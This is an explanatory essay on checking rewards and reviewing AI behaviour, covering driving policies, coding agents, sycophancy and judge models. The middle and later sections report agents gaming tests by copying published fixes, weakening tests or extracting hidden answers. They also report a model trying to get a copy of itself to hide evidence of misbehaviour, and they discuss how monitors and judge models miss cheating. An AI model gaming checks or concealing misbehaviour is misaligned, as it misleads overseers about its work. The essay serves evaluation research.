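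Systems that select reward functions by benchmark score inherit any fault in that score. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

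Those two scripts suggest that a designer can test a reward before training with little effort, by writing a plainly ridiculous policy, running it in the simulator and seeing what it earns. As with the pair of motorway drives, though, the designer has to imagine the bad behaviour first. A designer might not anticipate, for instance, that a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch could press on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons. One policy in the same study did this while scoring well on the benchmark's reward.

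### Scoring agreement with people's preferences

A designer with many pairs to compare may want a single number for how well a reward matches people's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose one called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the designer then checks each pair against the reward:

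score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an average return of 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of options. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

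The score is much less sensitive to a missing attribute. Suppose the four options are driving with a headway of 2 seconds, driving with a headway of 0.4 seconds, staying parked and crashing, and that a person ranks them in that order. A reward that ignores headway ties the first two and gets the other five pairs right, so it scores 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. With 12 trajectories there are 66 pairs, and a single tie would lower the score only to 0.99. If the set left out the 0.4-second drive, the score would be 1. The individual pairs therefore still need checking when the score is high, especially as the formula gives a mild preference the same weight as one on which lives depend.

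The choice of trajectories matters for the same reason. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a diverse set, and generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200, which is encouraging, though the game is small. But if all the agents that generate driving trajectories follow other cars at the same distance, even 1,200 drives won't show whether the reward depends on headway.

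The score helped eleven practitioners choose the better of two reward functions. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas and ranked trajectories, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. They also reported less mental effort with the score. But the ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so the experiment did not test what happens when an expert's preferences are mistaken or incomplete.

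In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the rewards of the six who saw the score landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

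The study assumes, in a footnote, that the eight terms are enough to express the objective. Participants could change the weights of those terms but not add a ninth, so the experiment shows that the score helps with wrong weights but provides no evidence about missing attributes.

The same limit applies when a computer learns the weights. Muslimani and colleagues developed a training method that raises the score directly and gives little influence to preferences that the reward badly contradicts, which protects the result from labelling mistakes. But they note that a preference may also be impossible to fit because it depends on something the reward's terms don't capture. Those preferences could be the best clue to a missing attribute, so they are worth reading before a designer treats them as noise.

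In experiments with the racing game Gran Turismo 7, researchers described timid driving partly as a tendency to keep a distance from other cars, but learned only the reward weights for overtaking and collisions. The resulting AI drivers overtook less, collided less and left the track less often than those trained on the default reward. None of the reported measures shows how closely they followed other cars.

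### Searching for situations that expose a fault

In a domain as complex as driving, nobody can imagine every pair of trajectories worth comparing. Abouelazm and colleagues make this objection to the loophole check in particular, calling it impractical to verify by hand whether a driving reward encourages undesired behaviour. They found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards besides Knox and colleagues' checks. As a first step towards automation, they suggest programs that generate dangerous scenarios and check whether the policy has an accident. Such programs can't be used until there is a policy to test, and they would still miss a tailgating car that always stops in time.

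*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that looks for situations likely to reveal a flaw in the current reward, so that the designer can revise it. The method led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or picking those that looked hardest. One of the most useful situations looked easy, with only two other cars on the road, but it caused the self-driving car to crash. The experiments used a simulated designer who knew the true reward. A human designer shown a car following 12 metres behind another would still have to recognise that something was wrong.

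Checking the formula also can't show everything that will happen when a policy is trained on it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, 2023) found that rewards learned from data can fail when used to train a new policy. How badly they failed could depend on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories it had learned from. The paper therefore calls for more evaluations in which researchers train a new policy on the reward and see how it behaves.

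## What do people find when they review behaviour directly?

Checking a reward formula reveals a fault only if somebody imagines the bad behaviour first. In qualitative review, people inspect a trained policy's trajectories for anything undesirable, so they can notice tailgating and object to it without having predicted it.

### Ten driving clips

Suppose a team has trained a motorway driving policy that passes all its tests, and has time to watch ten 30-second clips. Randomly chosen clips show what the policy normally does. The clips with the highest reward are a good place to look for reward hacking. Near-failures, such as the clips with the lowest time to collision, can reveal a threshold that is too loose. If the team still has an older policy, they can also run both policies in the same situations and watch the moments where they differ.

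The first reviewer watches all ten clips and writes down anything undesirable, without a list of things to look for. This reviewer then groups the notes into categories and defines each one. A second reviewer watches the same clips and applies the definitions without seeing the first reviewer's labels.

| Clip | Reason for choosing it | First reviewer's note | First reviewer's label | Second reviewer's label |
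|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Nothing | None | None |
| 2 | Random | Sits right behind a van on an empty road | Too close | Too close |
| 3 | Random | Nothing | None | None |
| 4 | Random | Stays in the overtaking lane for no reason | Blocks others | Blocks others |
| 5 | High reward | Hugs a lorry so that nobody can move in | Too close | Too close |
| 6 | High reward | Very near the car ahead in heavy traffic | Too close | Too close |
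| 7 | Near-failure | Brakes hard because it left no room | Too close | Too close |
| 8 | Near-failure | Swerves round a slow car at the last moment | Late lane change | Late lane change |
| 9 | Policies differ | Doesn't drop back when a car moves in ahead, as the old policy did | Too close | None |
| 10 | Policies differ | Speeds up and shuts out a car on the slip road | Blocks others | Blocks others |

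The reviewers agree about "too close" on nine of the ten clips, but they would agree on some clips by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reviewer applied the label to five clips and the second to four. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have applied it to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of clips and both would have withheld it from 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With so few clips, changing one label can change kappa considerably. If the second reviewer had also withheld the label from clip 7, kappa would have been 0.6.

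The reviewers disagree about clip 9 because the other driver created the short gap, and the second reviewer didn't blame the car for it. The definition evidently needs to specify how soon the car should drop back after another driver moves in front of it.

The last step is to count how often the policy tailgates. The first reviewer found tailgating in half the clips, but that share can't be used as an estimate because the team picked six of the clips for being unusual. One of the four random clips showed tailgating, and four clips are far too few for a useful rate. The six unusual clips are better for discovering problems than for measuring them. For example, both of the high-reward clips showed tailgating, which is a reason to suspect the reward.

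What reviewers notice also depends on what the recording shows. A gap of 12 metres is tailgating at 30 m/s but a comfortable 1.5 seconds at 8 m/s, and the two would look alike from above without a speed reading. Even a perfect recording of the road doesn't show how the driver ahead feels about the car behind.

### Does the return fall without the behaviour?

When reviewers find behaviour they dislike, they can apply the loophole check of Knox and colleagues by making a minimal edit that removes the behaviour and comparing the return before and after. The original and edited trajectories also form the pair needed for the preference test.

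Suppose the reward is 1 per kilometre, minus 0.05 for each uncomfortable manoeuvre. Three of the clips then give three different results.

| Clip | Edit | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The car starts 48 metres further back, another driver moves into the gap, and the car slows down | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | The car starts 48 metres further back on an empty road | 0.90 | 0.90 |
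| 8 | The car changes lanes earlier and smoothly | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Removing the tailgating in clip 5 lowers the return, so the reward favours tailgating and the policy has probably learned to exploit a loophole. Removing the behaviour in clip 2 leaves the return unchanged, which suggests that the reward is missing an attribute. The policy may have carried over a habit that earns reward in traffic. Removing the late swerve in clip 8 raises the return, so the reward already discourages it. Either training hasn't yet removed late swerves or they bring some benefit outside the clip.

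The result for clip 5 depends on a guess that somebody would have moved into the larger gap. If nobody had, the return would have stayed at 0.90. Editing a recording always involves guessing how other people would have responded, but in a simulator the team can rerun the scene and see how the simulated drivers respond.

Knox and colleagues warn that subtle loopholes, which limit performance without ruining it, are harder to spot by watching. The one example they identify in the driving papers is a racing car that always steered towards the centre of the track, which its reward encouraged. This kept the car from taking the best line, but it probably looked like tidy driving to a casual viewer.

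### Judges who explain their ratings

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) tried a related kind of review on a video game. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, they showed 60 people pairs of short videos of a character running to a target. The judges decided which video was more likely to show a human player, explained why, and rated their certainty. When a human was paired with an AI agent, they picked the human 84% of the time in one study and 77% in the other. Both agents reached the target reliably, so their success rates did not reflect the differences the judges saw.

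Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, first watched the two agents and saw that they swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The agents' reward covered reaching the target quickly without dying, but had no term for smooth turning or for hitting walls. Milani and colleagues then trained a third agent with a penalty for each of the three faults and finer control over its turns.

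After training, all three agents needed about 12 seconds to reach the target. Online judges, 50 for each old agent and 92 for the new one, each watched six pairs of videos. The median judge picked the human 83% of the time against either old agent, but only 50% of the time against the new one, the same as guessing. The faults found by informal inspection apparently mattered to other people too, though the experiment doesn't show which of the changes made the difference.

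Two annotators then categorised the judges' explanations, following much the same steps as for the notes on the driving clips. They started from a list of categories based on earlier work, labelled some answers together and others separately, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. They ended with six categories: smooth movement, a sense of purpose, avoiding collisions, responding to the surroundings, resemblance to the judge's own play, and plain intuition. Their average kappa was 0.84 on the 53 answers they had used to settle the definitions, and 0.78 on 99 answers from the main set of 395. Most of the remaining disagreements were over ambiguous answers, so they chose one annotator's labels at random.

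The judges' expectations also affected how they interpreted what they saw. In their explanations, judges who were usually right tended to cite smooth movement as a sign of a human, while those who were often wrong tended to cite it as a sign of a machine, as if they expected an AI agent to move perfectly.

Many judges may also have misunderstood the question, which asked who moved more like a person in the real world. Of the 53 answers, two were clearly about the real world, 11 were about how people play video games, and 40 could have been about either.

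The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They reported the same median uncertainty for the new agent, where they were guessing, as for one of the old agents, where they were mostly right.

Judgements may also depend on what else reviewers have seen. In both of Devlin and colleagues' studies, judges directly compared the same two AI agents. On average, 78% of judges in one study found a particular agent more human-like, but only 62% did in the other. The researchers had matched the videos, so they suspect that the judges' standards had shifted because of their other comparisons, which were between the human and a different agent in each study. A team might likewise rate a mediocre policy too highly after reviewing a bad one.

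### What reviewers find in code that passes

In coding, METR has compared tests with human review twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. Without seeing the developers' tests, the agent passed them 38% of the time (95% confidence interval 19–57%). METR then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged none ready to merge.

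| Fault | Share of the 4 passing patches | Share of the 11 failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Faults outside the main function were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. Four patches are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that passing the tests was associated with better documentation or tidier code. METR estimated that passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job.

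These were rough estimates by people who didn't maintain either project. They worked from a list of five faults, so their review was less open-ended than the review of the driving clips. METR notes that the patches may have had other problems. Both projects also have high standards, and an agent might do better on projects where documentation matters less. Still, reading the runs revealed a problem that wasn't on the list. In several runs, the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, which a purely automatic score would have counted as successes.

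In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would have declined about half of the passing patches. METR recruited people who maintain the projects, which met the objection about outsiders. They reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would, gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close each patch was to being ready. After correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under their review than under the tests.

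The conditions differed slightly from those of ordinary work. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches, since nearly all of the 15 earlier ones lacked adequate tests. Each of those 15 had at least three of the five faults.

The maintainers may have been too strict, since they also rejected some of the human patches that their projects had already merged. But on average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being ready, so most of their doubts were about final details. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, accepting any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way there. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

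The gap between test results and maintainers' judgements was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer. METR found no sign that maintainers grew harsher or more lenient when they saw the same issue again with another model's patch.

The difference looks larger when METR converts it into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is confident that the gap is large but considers the exact figures less stable than its usual estimates.

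Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newest model in the study, and later models may do better. A more recent benchmark by the company Cognition uses criteria that maintainers wrote. *FrontierCode* (2026), an article by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that the best model met these criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks.

### Testers who felt that something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each kind of check had found before the release.

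The automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, but none of the checks required for release tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

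The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared, because such trials rely partly on how often people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward. The model did well in the trial after learning to earn similar approval in training. OpenAI believes that adding this feedback, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

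Some of the harm may not have been visible in any single conversation. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A supportive answer can look kind in a transcript even if months of constant agreement might leave the person worse off.

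The testers may deserve less credit than they seem to in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well, so "slightly off" may have been a common remark. Relying on intuition wasn't a sign of a good judge in the video-game study either, since accurate and inaccurate judges did so about equally often.

A vague feeling is more useful as the start of a review than as its result. The testers could have collected the conversations that felt wrong, written down what was wrong with each, and asked colleagues to look for the same problems in a random sample. They could then have reported how often the model "agrees with the user when it shouldn't", and a count is harder to overrule than an impression. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good.

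### Reading transcripts for cheating

Reviewing a language-model agent usually means reading its transcripts. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends this to catch cheating and more basic faults, such as a broken tool, but warns that reading transcripts by hand can take prohibitively long. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts, including some from runs in which METR told the model to misbehave. People reviewed 2,690 of them, about a quarter. At 15 minutes per transcript, one person would need 68 working weeks to read the whole collection.

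METR uses quick filters to decide which runs to read. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), one filter selects the runs with the highest scores, and the other is a language model that flags suspicious runs. The score filter doesn't help when a task is graded only pass or fail, because all passing runs get the same score. Both filters also select many runs that contain no reward hacking, so a person has to make the final decision about each one.

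METR compared the two filters on a set of runs by one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both filters picked out the same two cases of reward hacking. The language model alone picked out two more, and the high-score filter alone picked out one. Using only one filter would therefore have missed some of the five known cases, and any case that both filters missed would not appear in the comparison.

Whether evaluators count a run as cheating can decide the outcome of a whole evaluation, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often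 in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows come from the same runs, yet the last estimate is about 24 times the first. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for finding a loophole. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model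 cheats, so the rate can't be attributed to the model alone.

METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. According to METR, this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

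METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, so training put less pressure on the model to disguise its intentions there. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught other incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer such signs, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A reviewer who finds nothing in the transcripts can't tell whether a model behaves well or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, and METR believes settling the question would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

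## Can AI models do the reviewing?

People can read only a small share of what a system does, so developers increasingly use language or vision-language models, called judge models, to assess its behaviour. Judge models can do two different jobs. In scoring, the model checks each trajectory against a rubric (a list of criteria) that somebody has written. In discovery, the model helps to find patterns that nobody listed.

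A rubric can cover things a unit test can't, such as whether the documentation is clear. But it is still a finite set of violation tests, applied by a model instead of code. If a driving rubric covers only collisions, lanes and comfort, even a very capable judge that sticks to it will ignore tailgating. Only discovery addresses unmeasured behaviour directly, although a criterion such as "needs attention" can add a little discovery to a rubric.

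### A judge that decides which driving rules apply

Fixed driving rules often penalise sensible behaviour, such as crossing a lane line to get round roadworks. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a vision-language model to correct this. The system keeps seven rules from EPDMS, the scoring formula of NAVSIM v2, which cover collisions, time to collision, lane keeping, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, progress and comfort.

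For each clip, the model receives four frames, each with a front camera view and a map view from above. It labels every rule as useful or questionable in that situation, and ordinary code then calculates the score:

score = (g₁w₁s₁ + … + g₇w₇s₇) / (g₁w₁ + … + g₇w₇)

Here s is the car's result on a rule, from 0 to 1, w is the rule's weight, and g is 1 if the model marks the rule as useful and 0 if not. Suppose there are seven rules with equal weights, and a car passing roadworks gets 0 for lane keeping and direction but 1 for the other five. With all seven rules, it scores 5/7, or about 0.71. If the model switches off the two rules that don't fit the situation, it scores 5/5, or 1.

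To train and test the system, Sun and colleagues searched more than 300,000 clips of human driving for segments that scored badly on the rules. Annotators watched 10,732 of these segments, judged whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances, and briefly explained why. The researchers cut the segments into 33,577 two-second windows, 15.3% of which were labelled unreasonable. They kept 1,083 windows for testing, 23.3% of which were labelled unreasonable.

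The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50. The table also shows how often each method agreed with the annotators when any score above 0.7 counted as reasonable.

| Method | AUC | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every window reasonable | 50.0 | 76.7% |
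| EPDMS, with all rules always on | 57.7 | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4, scoring the driving directly | 48.6 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring the driving directly | 56.6 | 65.7% |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 78.0 | 81.0% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9 | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators about three-quarters of the time, which is unimpressive compared with a judge that approves everything. Its AUC shows that its scores did not separate good driving from bad at all. Reporting only a judge's agreement with people can hide this problem when most of the behaviour is acceptable.

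Both the rules and the training helped. The smaller model's AUC was 50.1 when it scored the driving directly and without training. The rules alone raised it to 56.1, training alone to 68.7, and the two together to 78.0. Sun and colleagues think the rules help because vision-language models are poor at judging exact positions. In one left turn, for example, direct scoring did not detect that the car had strayed from its lane.

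### Why this doesn't help with tailgating

DriveJudge can switch rules off but cannot add new ones. The tailgating car on the motorway gets full marks on all seven rules, so it scores 1 whichever ones the model keeps.

The choice of clips also limits what the results can show. Sun and colleagues selected driving that the rules had marked down, so the annotators mostly saw possible false alarms, and they judged about 85% of the windows reasonable. The data therefore contain a lot of evidence about good driving that scores badly but very little about bad driving that scores well. Some of the unreasonable windows may well show tailgating, since "safety buffer" is one of the five kinds of failure in the labels. But a driver who tailgated smoothly in the middle of the lane would probably not have been in the sample. Choosing clips with low EPDMS scores also makes the metric look worse than it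 would on ordinary driving.

This choice had a good practical reason. At a failure rate of 15.3%, people need to label about 130 windows to find 20 failures. Labels on high-scoring windows are the ones that would show what the rules miss, but if people would reject only 1% of those windows, finding 20 failures would take 2,000 labels.

Sun and colleagues also used DriveJudge to rescore eight existing driving systems. All eight scores rose by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they take as a sign that rule-based scores underrate modern systems. That may be true, but a judge trained to drop rules on which reasonable drivers score badly will tend to raise scores. The rise isn't evidence that the systems have fewer unmeasured faults. The tests also used only fixed recordings, in which other road users don't respond to the car.

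### A rubric for cheating in code

Rubrics for coding agents can be much more detailed. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research and checked its SWE-bench Verified runs for reward hacking. Their rubric has 17 codes. Eleven can lead to a verdict of hacking, including those for downloading the published fix, weakening a test, telling the testing tool to skip a test, and writing a special case for the example in the bug report. The other six select runs for review or record separate problems, such as a new test that can't fail.

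The review first used simple text searches to pick out 546 of 2,499 runs, then had judge models examine them. The judges confirmed hacking in 31 of these (5.7%), so nearly all the flags were false positives by the judges' standard. The searches were deliberately broad, but the judges did not examine the other 1,953 runs, so they could not catch any hacking the searches missed.

Many of the false positives look suspicious until somebody checks the details. An agent that reads a project's old versions is usually debugging, while one that reads a version made after the bug report may be copying the answer. Dates are the best way to tell the two apart. Issue numbers can mislead, because some projects number bug reports and code changes separately. Changing a test can also be legitimate. In one project the correct repair removed an error message, so the agent was right to edit the test that checked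 for it.

False positives are a general problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest runs. It flags 18 cheating runs and 49 honest ones, so 73% of its flags are wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore tell the judge that most candidates are false positives and that a false alarm is worse than an abstention. This probably makes the confirmed cases more reliable, but it makes the judge more likely to leave doubtful cases unflagged.

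Three models voted on each case. They agreed 93% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers) of 0.75. These figures measure how often the models agreed with each other, not with people. The researchers had earlier used cases they settled by hand to check the rubric's rules for telling old versions from later ones.

The published totals need some caution. The paper's main text gives the share of runs with a confirmed attempt as 2.5% and a caption gives it as 3.07%, but 31 out of 2,499 is 1.2%. Kim and colleagues also report that their test software blocked every attempt, but their worked example of a "confirmed effective" hack is a run that passed with a patch almost identical to the hidden solution.

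### Four judges of the same runs

Judges can interpret the same rubric differently, so the choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents had to repair faults in running software, such as a messaging service with a badly configured database. Ordinary code checked whether each repair had worked, and a judge model then gave every run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counted as suspicious, for behaviour such as looking for solution files, and a score of at least 0.85 meant that the agent had deliberately tried to pass the checks without making the intended repair.

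Four models judged the runs under the same settings. The percentages below cover the 2,272 runs that all four scored.

| Judge | Runs flagged | Runs at 0.85 or above | Refused, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% | 11 |

Someone who used Opus 5 as the judge would report suspicious behaviour in about one run in seven, while someone who used Astra would report it in two out of three. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67.

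Astra and Opus 5.5 disagree mostly about how bad a run must look to be flagged, not about which runs look worse. They put only 51.0% of runs in the same category, but the most they could have agreed on was 51.9%, given how often each used each category. So Opus 5.5 flagged hardly any runs that Astra cleared. Their scores also ranked the runs in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85. A team could use either judge to decide which runs to read first, but shouldn't publish either one's count as the rate of cheating.

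Fu and colleagues point out that similar rankings don't show that the judges are right, and say that the judges' agreement needs further investigation, including against runs that people have observed. Opus 5.5 also left almost a quarter of the runs unscored because its provider refused the requests. The refused runs may well contain more attack-like behaviour than the rest, in which case the judge is missing the runs that most need review.

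### Mistakes that judges have in common

A developer can ask several judges and take a majority vote, as Kim and colleagues did. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of bad runs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misses 10.4%. If all three miss the same runs, the majority still misses 20%, even though the judges agree perfectly. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially among models with similar training.

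A judge can also share errors with the system it judges. In Incident-Arena, Astra and both Claude models served as both agents and judges, so each scored some of its own runs. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) provides some evidence on whether this matters. In Petri, an "auditor" model plays the users and simulates the software around the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, and the published scores average all 25 combinations. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. Averaging dilutes this kind of bias, but it can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

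The wording of the prompt also affects a judge's results. Petri's judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even though the rubric explicitly said not to, apparently because it contained something else worth reporting. Adding other categories, such as "disappointing behavior", sometimes reduced this. Judges also invented fewer details when they had to extract quotations from the transcript before summarising it. Anthropic says the overall scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, and advises users to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts that people have reviewed.

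An AI reviewer may recognise an exploit only after being told about it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a step in which a coding agent searched a project's history, where it could find the published fix. The model called this "a routine investigation step" and treated it as a problem only after the researchers had given it a report describing the exploit. Rubric scoring has the same weakness, since it relies on somebody having already discovered the behaviour.

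### Searching thousands of transcripts

Discovery tools, such as Docent from the research organisation Transluce, try to show people the parts of a large collection that are worth reading. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* explains that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common way to use Docent. A person asks a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A model answers it separately for each transcript, and a further step groups the answers by cause. This can reveal causes that nobody expected, but the person still has to think of the question. Docent also has an agent that takes much broader questions, such as why a system keeps failing on a benchmark. Another part of the tool helps turn a vague concern, such as "cheating", into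 a detailed rubric. Transluce recommends using such rubrics to measure how common a behaviour is.

3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page on Transluce reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Analysis with Transluce's Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. This diagnosis was useful, but the benchmark score had already shown that something was wrong. The page also describes a Transluce project that trained models to search for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour. These models found ordinary-looking prompts that led a model to encourage self-harm, which is closer to discovering a fault that nobody was measuring.

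Models that analyse transcripts also make mistakes. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), by Transluce's Docent team, warns that coding agents may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples. It proposes recording the analysis as a series of steps with their inputs, prompts and outputs, so that a person can check how the model reached its conclusion.

Petri too depends on people for ideas. Anthropic found that current models aren't very good at inventing audit strategies, but are good at producing variations on one a person has written. A broad set of scenarios can still turn up surprises. In some scenarios, models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional company they worked for. Anthropic's researchers read these transcripts, identified four factors that might influence the behaviour, and varied them in controlled experiments. Models sometimes tried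 to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### Comparing two sets of runs

A reviewer can also compare two groups of runs and look for what appears in one but not the other. The reviewer then doesn't need a list of faults, because the differences suggest where to look.

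The Hodoscope software does this for coding agents. It divides each transcript into single actions, and a language model summarises every action in general terms, so that searching for a function looks much the same in any project. The software then places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. For each group of runs, it calculates the following at every point on the map:

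difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

It colours the areas with large positive differences red. A person clicks on actions in those areas, reads them and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used it to find a new flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that deletes code from a project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The deleted code was still in the project's history. On the map, the model MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands that searched this history, and closer reading showed that the model was copying the deleted code. When the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and its average run time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

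Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and each of the other four lost two. Any one model could lose two tasks by chance, but it is less likely that all four would.

The researchers also checked how quickly Hodoscope led them to known faults. Reading actions in its recommended order, a reviewer would reach the first confirmed case after an average of 1 action on Commit0, 4 on ImpossibleBench and 3 on SWE-bench. In random order, it would take 6, 91 and 29. The comparison between groups mattered mainly on ImpossibleBench, where removing it raised the average from 4 actions to 62. These averages measure how soon a reviewer finds one example of a fault, not what share of all faults they would find.

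Telling judges which behaviours have been discovered can improve their scoring. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the behaviours they had found to the judges' prompts, the weaker judges' AUC rose by up to 6.5 points.

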